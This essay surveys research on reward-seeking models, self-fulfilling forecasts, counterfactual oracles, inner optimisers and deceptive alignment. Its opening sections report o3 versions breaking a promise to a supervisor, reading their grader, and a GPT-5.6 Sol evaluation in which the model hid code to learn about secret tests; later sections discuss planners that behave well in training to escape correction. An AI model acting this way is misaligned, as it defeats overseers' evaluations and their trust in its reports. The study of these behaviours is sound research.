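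A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another, and the other learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies used a given style. It is positive when the model followed the grader's preference rather than the users'. This resembles the earlier test of a predictor, which changed the effects of an answer while keeping the evidence the same.

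The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. On average, it changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. Training had therefore mainly increased the model's sensitivity to the grader rather than its deference to authority in general.

The effect also extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The full results are in the research paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*:

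| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and it would have done well in a safety test that gave it that impression.

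Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. That version's grader gap averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood considered a weaker case.

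Some models also target the grading process directly. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts. They also cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The test compared versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Højmark and colleagues found that the strength of the trend in o3 varied between tests, and they make no claim about tasks unlike those they used.

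One possible reason for such differences is the variety of training tasks. The online post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model in which an AI system can earn reward either through skills specific to each task or through reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader wants. Knowledge of graders may be useful in many tasks, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, and gives an advantage on average, it becomes dominant once the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. If this holds in real training, developers who broaden a model's training to make it more generally useful could also make it more attentive to its grader.

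The post's author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve performance when the system reasons about the grader. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the difficulty of learning an extra skill. If reasoning about the grader helps only when the system can already do the task, training might just keep improving that ability.

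Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training procedures. The researchers think that knowing which pressures make misaligned traits more common would help developers address the causes.

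## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster can still influence the world when nothing in its training rewards influence. Even one trained only on records of past outcomes affects what depositors and investors do once they read its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues call such forecasts performative. In one of their examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a high default risk, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change traffic, and share-price forecasts change what people buy. A predictor that has no goal must still return some forecast, and which one it returns affects what happens next.

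### Consistent forecasts

A forecast is consistent if it is still correct after its own publication has had its effect. Let f(q) be the probability of an event once people have read the forecast q. Consistency then means

q = f(q),

and mathematicians call such a q a fixed point of f. Bengio and colleagues write the condition with their predictor's estimate in place of f:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

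In words, if the question states that the system will release q, the predictor returns q.

Suppose a local paper prints a forecast q of the probability that a concert will sell out. A higher forecast makes more people hurry to buy tickets before they run out, so the actual probability is 0.3 + 0.5q. The forecast is correct only when q = 0.3 + 0.5q, which gives q = 0.6. A printed forecast of 0.4 leads to a probability of 0.5, and a printed forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.7.

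The concert has only one consistent forecast because raising q by 0.1 changes ticket buyers' behaviour only enough to raise the probability by 0.05. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that there is always exactly one consistent forecast when a forecast's influence is damped like this. If the influence is only continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, there is at least one.

There may also be several. In their version of the bank run, the probability of a run after the newspaper prints p is

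f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are consistent. As in the earlier bank example, each would look accurate to anyone who checked it against the results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) takes this concern further by describing predictors that actively shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which means roughly that no practical test could tell the two apart. It then examines whether such predictors have any real value.

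Where influence does jump, there may be no consistent forecast. Suppose the central bank lends to any bank whose published probability of a run is 0.5 or more. The actual probability of a run is 0.1 with the loan and 0.7 without it. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low, and every forecast of 0.5 or more is too high.

Perdomo and colleagues define the matching idea for whole models. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the stable model's own predictions bring about. Their biased coin shows how this differs from the performatively optimal model described earlier, which may lower its loss by changing the data. If a forecast of 1/2 + θ makes the chance of heads 1/2 + μ + εθ, the stable model has

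θ = μ/(1 − ε),

and the optimal one has

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

They agree only when ε, the strength of the influence, is zero. With μ and ε both at 0.2, the formulas give the accurate forecast of 0.75 and the overconfident 0.83 from the earlier coin example.

Developers may reach a stable model by retraining on the results. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this works if the loss function is suitably curved and small changes in the model do not change the data too much. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The later paper *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning algorithms with low regret tend towards stability when deployed, with no such limit on how people react. Regret is the amount by which a learner's total loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight.

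Forecasts can be stable in this broader sense and still be inaccurate. In the central bank example, a forecaster that always published the average rate of runs so far would stay close to 0.5. About two thirds of its forecasts would be just below 0.5, where the true probability of a run is 0.7, and the rest would be at or just above 0.5, where the true probability is 0.1. The average outcome would be 0.5, as forecast, but the forecast would be wrong for every bank.

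### When a false report scores better

Suppose that the concert forecaster picks the number with the lowest expected Brier penalty. For a published forecast q and a resulting probability f, the penalty is (q − f)² + f(1 − f), as before. Substituting f = 0.3 + 0.5q, the squares cancel and leave

0.3 − 0.1q.

The penalty falls all the way up to q = 1.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log loss |
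|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 (consistent) | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | infinite |

The forecaster therefore reports that the concert is certain to sell out, although one in five such concerts will not. If nobody read the forecasts, the same Brier score would reward reporting the true probability. Under the log loss, reporting certainty risks too large a penalty, but the best report is still about 0.82, well above the 0.71 probability of a sell-out that results.

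The concert belongs to a family of cases that Oesterheld and colleagues study, in which f is a straight line. In this family, a small difference in the circumstances can make the best report very inaccurate. If the slope stays at 0.5 and the consistent forecast drops from 0.6 to 0.51, the best report under the Brier score is still 1.

They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For every such rule, and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a form of damped influence that makes this forecast the only consistent one while some other report scores better. The proof starts from an imaginary world in which the outcome's probability always equals the forecast. The forecaster can then choose any probability, and some choices score better than the given forecast because they make the outcome easier to predict. The proof then shifts the outcome's probability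 very slightly towards the given forecast, so that only this forecast remains consistent. Expected scores change only slightly, so a report that was clearly ahead stays ahead.

The maximum error in the best-scoring report depends on how much influence the forecaster has. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the published probability can differ from the resulting one by at most half the slope of f. For the concert, that limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. In simulations, the limit was tight for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the largest gap shrinks, because every forecast comes close to making itself true and a forecast cannot go above 1.

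With two outcomes, a well-chosen scoring rule can keep the error small for any known limit on the forecaster's influence, but it has to penalise the same mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might be inaccurate at the probabilities where mistakes are barely penalised. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for weak influence the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence.

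Even under a rule that brings reports close to consistency, the forecaster will favour either the highest or the lowest forecast when several are consistent. For the bank with three consistent forecasts, that means 0.1 or 0.9, never 0.6. Under the ordinary Brier score, the best report for this bank is 1, which isn't consistent. Printing 1 raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and lowers the penalty to 0.054, compared with 0.09 for printing 0.1.

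*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. In Chan's model, which also includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes this incentive. Their usefulness elsewhere depends on whether anyone can carry out the audits.

### The Predict-O-Matic

All of these results concern a forecaster that chooses its report to score well. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about whether a trained predictor would behave that way. In the story, a company has built a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask about, and the characters disagree about what it will do.

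An intern argues that many questions will have several self-fulfilling answers, so the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs closer to what it should have said about past observations, whereas reinforcement learning would search for outputs that earn more reward. The machine might therefore never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, and its answers could cycle. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader profits most from events that other traders didn't foresee, and so may gain by causing them. Demski did not intend any of the characters to be entirely right.

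John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, defended a view close to the mathematician's. The word "dualist" alludes to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. A dualist predictor may have information about a machine on a desk whose forecasts people read, but it treats that machine like any other object and does not identify the machine as itself.

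Nothing in such a predictor's calculation favours self-fulfilling answers, because the forecast is the result of the calculation and not one of its inputs. Maxwell contrasts it with a stock analyst who plans to write that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst notices that the column would make investors sell, which would make the forecast false, and looks for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that would stay true after people read it. Prediction alone does not require this search, so someone would have to build it in or training would have to produce it.

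One commenter doubted that a capable predictor would remain dualist. If its training data described the predictor well enough for it to need a model of itself, it would contain both the machinery for making predictions and a description of that machinery. The commenter argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that using one set of machinery for both purposes is simpler. Maxwell answered that a program does not automatically have information about itself, just as having a brain does not make anyone a neuroscientist. They did not resolve the disagreement. Another commenter accepted the dualist picture for a predictor trained on fixed data, but not for one that learns from outcomes its own forecasts have affected, since such training can make self-fulfilling answers more common.

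Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, gives another reason to doubt the dualist defence. It describes ways a predictor could arrive at consistent forecasts without identifying anything as itself.

The simplest way to reach a fixed point is repeated use. Suppose the concert has a 0.4 probability of selling out if no forecast appears. The predictor returns 0.4 and the paper prints it. The next day the editor asks again, and the predictor, which now has yesterday's paper among its evidence, returns 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the paper prints each new answer, the next are 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, approaching the fixed point of 0.6. Nobody has searched for that point, since each answer just predicts the outcome from the latest evidence. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could converge in the same way.

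This process leads to the consistent 0.6, not the best-scoring 1.0. But where several forecasts are consistent, it can lead to a bad one. For the bank with three consistent forecasts, the forecast drifts down towards 0.1 if the first printed figure is just below 0.6, and up towards 0.9 if it is just above. A small error in the first forecast could determine whether the bank has a calm year or a probable run.

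A predictor might also reach a fixed point within a single answer. Suppose it predicts the future by drafting a story and revising the implausible parts, and its data show that another forecasting system is almost always right. A story in which an important person consults that system and gets a wrong forecast would then look implausible. The predictor may revise the forecast in the story to match the events, then revise the events to match what people would do after reading the new forecast, and continue until the two agree. In the comments, Maxwell conceded that this would not necessarily happen, since a revision that makes one part of the story more plausible may make another part less so.

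### Forecasting as if nobody will read

An older proposal is to have the system forecast what would happen if no one read its forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that their oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, is an agent that maximises reward. They also assume that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" is meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

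For each question there is a small chance of an "erasure". If an erasure happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares the answer with it and pays the reward. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads the answer. In that case the answer cannot affect F, so the usual algebra applies again and the best answer is the honest expectation of F given that nobody reads it.

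The price is that the answer describes a world its readers are not in. For the concert the oracle would return 0.4, and printing 0.4 would raise the probability to 0.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever people read a forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network forecast 6. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero for forecasts nobody read but not for published ones. (The consistent forecast for this company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so insisting on consistency would have raised its profit by three quarters.)

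The gap between forecast and outcome is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants forecasts that prevent what they predict. In the central bank example, where no forecast is consistent, a counterfactual oracle reports 0.7. This forecast turns out to be wrong, but it works as a warning because the central bank reads it and lends, which lowers the probability to 0.1.

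The method suits only questions whose answers can be marked by an automatic system that is hard to tamper with. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could then base its answer on a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, only one in a hundred of the oracle's answers is marked.

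*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the "planning world", the model world in which the system works out its answer. Users can then see every real answer, but the variant relies more on the planning world being a good model of what would happen without those answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. The list limits what the oracle can do, but people always read its answers, so it can still select an answer that comes true because they read it. The worst questions for it are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely. "Which share will do best this week?" could be such a question, if enough investors follow the answer.

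### Stating the deployment in the question

A predictor that takes questions in ordinary language does not need erasures, because the user can write the condition into the question. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking what would happen if people ignored the forecast and every other powerful predictor, and took no action. The user can then ask what would happen if people took a particular step.

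Bengio and colleagues' design does this by including the number that the system will release in the question. For the concert, their predictor would return 0.45 if the released number is 0.3, 0.6 if it is 0.6, and 0.8 if it is 1. Each of these questions has a single correct answer, even when there are several consistent forecasts or none. The number in the question doesn't depend on the predictor's answer, so honest answers again get the best expected score. Whoever decides what to publish is then responsible for consistency.

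A commenter on John_Maxwell's post warned that asking "What happens if we do A?" can pick out unrepresentative cases. For example, if people mostly do A when a forecast has alarmed them, an answer based on those cases describes alarmed people. Treating A as an intervention avoids this in principle, but the predictor still needs evidence about forecasts that are rarely released, such as a newspaper report that a concert is certain to sell out. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, harmless situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

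Conditional questions do not make an error-minimising forecaster safe, however. Oesterheld and colleagues cite research in which experts predict the outcome of each of several options and a decision-maker then chooses one. Only the chosen option produces an outcome to score, so an expert may score better by misreporting, for instance by making an option with a very predictable result look attractive. A forecaster scored on what happens afterwards has the same incentive if an editor uses its answers to decide what to print. The remedy therefore relies on the training rules that keep such scores away from the predictor.

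### Letting outside code choose

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what would follow from each release, and the scaffold then chooses one, again using explicit criteria that people can audit. If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold can choose the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the bank example, it would release 0.1 rather than 0.9. If none is consistent, it can release the one with the smallest gap between forecast and result.

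These criteria can conflict. In the central bank example, publishing a figure just below 0.5 gives the smallest gap, but the central bank then does not lend, and the probability of a run stays at 0.7. Publishing 0.5 doubles the gap but cuts the probability to 0.1. Bengio and colleagues accept both accuracy and safety as grounds for a choice, so the designers would have to decide which takes priority. Under a rule that favoured safety, the published figure would sometimes be wrong by the system's own calculations, and readers would need to know that.

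Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster whose training holds the outcome probabilities fixed at each step, so that accidents such as the starting point determine which consistent forecast it reaches. They think this could be safer than a forecaster that picks the most predictable future, but an accident can still lead to a forecast of 0.9 for the bank. They suggest using such a system only for questions with a single consistent forecast that is also desirable, which requires knowing in advance how people will react.

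### Is unchosen influence optimisation?

If a predictor output a 0.9 probability that a bank would fail, and this caused a run on the bank, the prediction would have changed the world a great deal. The predictor would have optimised the world only if it output 0.9 because of the effect that number would have.

When only one forecast is consistent, a system that reports it has no choice to make. Its answer still depends on the effect of publication. If ticket buyers reacted less, so that the concert sold out with probability 0.3 + 0.2q, the consistent forecast would drop from 0.6 to 0.375. The effect of publication is part of what is being predicted, as the closed bridge was for the route planner, so this dependence isn't evidence of agency, though it resembles the sign used in the earlier test. A better test changes a consequence that doesn't affect which forecasts are correct. For example,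 we could tell the predictor that its developers will buy it more computers if the concert sells out. A system that only looks for the consistent answer would still return 0.6.

When a question has more than one consistent forecast, a system can steer the outcome by choosing which one to publish. If 100 separate questions each had two consistent forecasts, the system could choose among 2^100 combinations of futures without publishing one inaccurate probability. That is 100 bits of control on the scale introduced earlier. If it chose the combination that best served some goal, it would be optimising the world by any reasonable definition, and no one could tell from its accuracy record. If starting weights or coin flips settled each case, the influence would be just as large but would not serve any goal.

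Consequence-invariance applies to this freedom because Bengio and colleagues count swapping consistent forecasts with equal prior probability as one of their shuffles. A predictor that matches the posterior must treat such forecasts alike, so any preference between them has to come from the scaffold, where people can read it. This protection depends on the prior, as it does in the random walk.

The boundary is less clear when people and a predictor adapt to each other. In the comments on John_Maxwell's post, Demski described someone who often asks a predictor to forecast what they will do and tends to follow the answer. The person becomes a little more predictable, the predictor's later forecasts reflect the new habits, and those habits become more regular still. Demski argued that the person and the predictor together perform a kind of optimisation, even though the learning algorithm never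 searches for a self-fulfilling forecast.

That process can harm a person by narrowing their life, even if the harm is unintended. It differs from an agent's work in what happens when somebody interferes. If the person stops asking the machine, its influence over them ends, whereas a system that aimed to keep their habits regular would have a reason to find another way to make them regular again.

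## Whether goals could arise inside a predictor by accident

Training a predictor only on fixed data never rewards it for influencing the world. The trained network might still contain a process that pursues a goal, which researchers call an inner optimiser or mesa-optimiser. The main reason to expect one is that a predictor has to anticipate the actions of people who plan, and the best way to do that may be to plan as well.

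*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks are like the cap, since gradient descent searched for their parameters and they apply the result. But a search can produce a system that does its own searching. Evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes and produced human brains, which plan for food, comfort and company. People can also use this ability to plan in ways that conflict with spreading their genes, as when they decide not to have children.

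### Why prediction might require planning

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when a trained system would do its own searching. They measure search in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system faces N kinds of situation that each need a completely different response. If it costs f(x) bits to build a system that can do x bits of search for itself, the amount of search behind each response is

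(P − f(x))/N + x.

In an example with invented numbers, training can supply 1,000 bits of optimisation in total (P = 1,000), and building a system that does x bits of its own search uses up 50x of them (f(x) = 50x). With 10 kinds of situation, training can prepare 100 bits of rules for each. Each bit of internal search would take 5 bits from the rules for every kind of situation, so the best system does no searching. With 1,000 kinds of situation, training can prepare only 1 bit of rules for each, while a system that relies entirely on its own search gets 20 bits. Training therefore favours a system that searches more strongly as the world becomes more varied.

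A searcher can also be simpler than the rules it replaces, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data. For example, a program that solves mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. Goals might also arise because predictors have to predict people. The bank forecaster must anticipate depositors and central bankers, and a network that can work out what a central banker will decide might use the same machinery to make decisions.

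Other considerations make it less likely that training produces a searcher. Searching takes time, so a limit on computation per answer favours prepared rules. Gradient descent also has to reach the searcher through small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may be no more useful than none. Hubinger and colleagues expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and offered no method for telling whether a given network contains one.

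In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said that once a model selects things by some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts". But such an objective need not be about affecting the world. A search makes a predictor agentic only if it ranks possible answers by the effects of giving them. The route planner described earlier searches thousands of routes for the fastest, and it would return the same route whatever effect showing it had. A bank forecaster might likewise search for the explanation that best fits a bank's accounts.

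### From planning to steering

The online post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a capable predictor would probably take this further step. A consequentialist here is a system that considers a very wide range of actions, including manipulative answers and hacking its own hardware, and uses whichever best serves its objective. The post accepts that training on a fixed dataset never rewards such actions, but argues that habits learned in training would extend to them. Long before a predictor could manipulate anyone, it would be making thousands of small decisions a second about which inputs to examine, which calculations to run first and when to stop. Training would have shaped all of these to serve accuracy. If the predictor later became able to obtain more computing power by breaking into a machine, it would naturally use that ability for accuracy too.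 The post presents this as a default assumption, not a confident prediction.

A commenter replied that the post assumes what it needs to show, because it starts with a consequentialist already trapped in a box. Developers fit predictors to past observations and then apply them to new ones. Gradient descent on past records works against any part of a network that gives worse answers now to make later questions easier.

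The author answered that an inner optimiser need never make this mistake. While it is weak, it does not know how to do better than predict honestly, and once it is strong, it can recognise that it is in training and behave well until deployment. The commenter replied that the same reasoning would apply to a network that predicts well in training but crashes or displays a picture of a paperclip in deployment. Such networks have the same training loss as an honest predictor, but nobody expects training to produce one that displays a paperclip. Gradient descent would also have to pass through half-competent schemers, which sometimes mistake training for deployment and predict less accurately as a result.

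The comparison with a crash slightly understates the post's argument, because planning might be useful during training and code that crashes a program is not. But that usefulness explains only why a network would contain a planner, and the planner's choices could still be limited to the current calculation.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar argument about directing attention. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such a planner would need a model of what its choices lead to. In a narrow model, its choices affect only the rest of the calculation. In a wide model, the calculation runs on a computer on Earth, and a choice might also affect engineers or the electricity supply. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because computer makers work hard to stop a calculation from affecting anything except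 its output. The narrow model is simpler, and a planner that holds it has no reason to look for ways to affect the world outside the calculation. Their paper is about models that predict what a person would do, but this reply applies to any predictor.

A good predictor already has a detailed model of Earth, computers included, but the wide model also needs a rule for inserting each imagined choice into one particular machine. Cohen and Hutter argue that this rule is needed because a planner has to compare choices, including ones it will never make, and a description of Earth covers only the choices it does make.

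This reply is persuasive for a predictor that has never encountered evidence of its own influence. It is weaker for the design Bengio and colleagues propose, because their predictor must learn to answer questions about what happens when the system releases a given forecast. Those questions concern released answers, not a planner's internal choices, but learning to answer them would already give the predictor much of the wide model.

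Yudkowsky has also argued that anything able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose a predictor works out how a manufacturer would make computers, and the plan is to send certain emails. The predictor then has a description of those emails in its memory. The plan would take effect only if something sent them, and predicting the manufacturer does not require that. The routine would be dangerous if its list of actions were the predictor's own outputs. But nobody outside the machine plans using those outputs as actions, so the need to predict people does not explain why the routine would.

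An inner planner might also pursue something other than accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. Its training record would be the same whether it had learned to look for doors or for red things, and only a maze with a blue door would show which it had learned.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

A planner with the wrong goal might behave well in training to avoid being changed, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. They illustrate it with an agent that moves around a small grid for five rounds. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. The developers correct its goal if it goes to B in either of the first two rounds, but not after that. If it goes to B in the first round, it gets there only once, because its corrected goal then sends it to A, whereas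 if it goes to A for the first two rounds, it can go to B in the other three.

This strategy makes sense only if the agent's goal extends beyond the next update to its parameters, the agent knows that something is selecting it and roughly what for, and it expects the threat of correction to end.

A predictor might well learn about its own training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that one forecasting technology shares could receive data about current AI and infer its own situation. The condition about long-lasting goals is harder for a predictor to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think such goals are most likely to arise where training requires them, for instance because an action in one round affects later rounds. Training a predictor to answer unconnected questions about old bank records does not require such goals.

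Cohen and Hutter add that the examples in the 2019 paper all concern reinforcement learning, and they doubt that the strategy would work in a predictor even if one attempted it. During training, the network must contain a part that computes accurate predictions. The scheming planner's only useful job is to approve them, and a part that always approves would do that equally well. Gradient descent would therefore tend to repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful, such as finding exceptions to the usual prediction. The planner cannot prevent this by approving accurate predictions, because the updates that follow still change its parameters.

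If the planner and the predicting part share parameters, the argument is less direct. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learned to recognise both pictures and music and was then trained only on pictures. Its skill with music would fade as its parameters became more specialised. They expect an unused ability to scheme to fade in the same way, but they say this argument is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

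The two replies apply to different planners. A planner that only waits for deployment doesn't improve accuracy, so training should erode it. A planner that directs the calculation can improve accuracy, but it doesn't need to take account of its effects beyond that calculation. The remaining danger is a planner that is useful during training and also learns to take account of those wider effects, perhaps because the predictor's data describe them so thoroughly.

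### Hypotheses that contain a schemer

A predictor could also be misled by an agent that exists only in one of its explanations of the data. In 2016 Paul Christiano described how this might happen to a very powerful one. Among the programs that could have generated its data, some might describe a universe with intelligent beings who want to influence ours. These beings would reproduce our observations exactly, because they suspect that a predictor is testing explanations against those observations. Once the predictor relied on this explanation, the beings would deliberately give a wrong output at a moment they chose, and the predictor would repeat it. Christiano thought the argument was possibly, but not probably, correct for the systems people will build.

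The predictor's past accuracy would not expose this hypothesis, because it matches the ordinary one on every record before the forecast it distorts. Its influence therefore depends on its share of the prior. Suppose each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability, and the scheming hypothesis is 20 bits longer than an ordinary one that fits the data equally well. The ordinary hypothesis then has about a million times the weight. If the predictor averages over the two, the scheming hypothesis can change a forecast by no more than its share of the weight, so a forecast of 0.17 would change by at most one millionth. To do real harm, the scheming hypothesis would have to be about as short as the ordinary hypotheses that fit the data.

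Christiano thinks an explanation involving beings who choose to imitate only important places might be simpler than an ordinary one. An ordinary explanation must specify where in the universe the data come from, which takes a great many bits, and the beings' choice might save some of them. Cohen and Hutter reply that another hypothesis saves just as many bits without the beings. If the beings pick a world at random from those worth influencing, a program can pick from the same list directly, and including the beings only makes it longer. They also note that if the explanation with the beings really were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives.

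This seems right as long as the list can be described without describing the beings who would write it. The two sides have debated this extensively, and the answer depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

Bengio and colleagues argue instead that their own predictor's posterior can include models of malicious agents without the predictor becoming one, just as a historian can explain a fraud. If such a model came to dominate, they expect people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data. They also expect it to make the system more cautious, because a hypothesis about a malicious agent predicts that the agent will do harm. That reasoning works for a schemer inside the modelled world, such as a fraudster at a bank, but Christiano's beings would be a harder case because they would also control what their hypothesis predicts about harm.

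### The sparsity argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor whose errors add up to serious harm is very unlikely, whether those errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. They do not try to prove that an inner optimiser cannot arise.

They start with a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a guardrail, which is code that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of H too much. They measure risk in log-odds. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. If the threshold is 0.7, a dangerous predictor more than doubles the odds of H. These probabilities come from the posterior, so the definition only counts hazards that the evidence reveals.

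A dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm repeatedly, or the guardrail would stop it. The argument applies only to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, such as a scheme that needs thousands of misjudged answers. It would not cover a bank run that one bad forecast could start.

Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. The bound uses two quantities:

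- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how far training can raise that share. In every band and at every step, the share is at most C_bad times what it was before training.

The theorem states that the probability of having a dangerous predictor at any step of training is at most C_bad × R_shell.

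The proof is short. Let ν_t(B) be the probability that the predictor is in band B at step t, and ν_t(dangerous | B) the probability that it is dangerous if it is in that band. Adding up the bands gives

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ ν_t(dangerous | B) × ν_t(B).

The definition of C_bad implies that each ν_t(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad × ν_0(dangerous | B), where ν_0 refers to the start of training. The definition of R_shell implies that this product is at most C_bad × R_shell. The probabilities ν_t(B) add up to 1, so the whole sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

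An invented example with three bands and C_bad = 10 shows how the pieces fit together:

| Loss band | Dangerous at the start, per million | Most that training allows, per million | Chance of being in this band after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Medium | 3 | 30 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 20 | 60% |

R_shell is 3 per million, so the theorem gives a limit of 30 per million. Weighting the bands by where training ends up gives a slightly lower limit of 22 per million. Training lowers the loss by moving predictors from one band to another, and it can do this by any amount, since only concentration on dangerous predictors within a band matters.

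### How rare dangerous predictors might be

The paper offers an idealised geometric case in which R_shell can be estimated. A predictor's errors are represented as an arrow that starts at the posterior, in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Predictors with equal loss have arrows of equal length, so the arrows' tips lie on a sphere. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, 10 of which matter for harm, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 0.1 of its arrow's squared length lies in those 10.

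For an arrow that points in a random direction, the average share in the 10 harmful dimensions is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A dangerous predictor needs ten times that. For d dimensions, of which m are harmful, and a threshold v above m/d, the probability is at most

exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) and b = m/d.

Here D = 0.1 × ln(10) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.1445. Multiplying by 500 gives about 72.2, and exp(−72.2) is about 4 × 10^−32.

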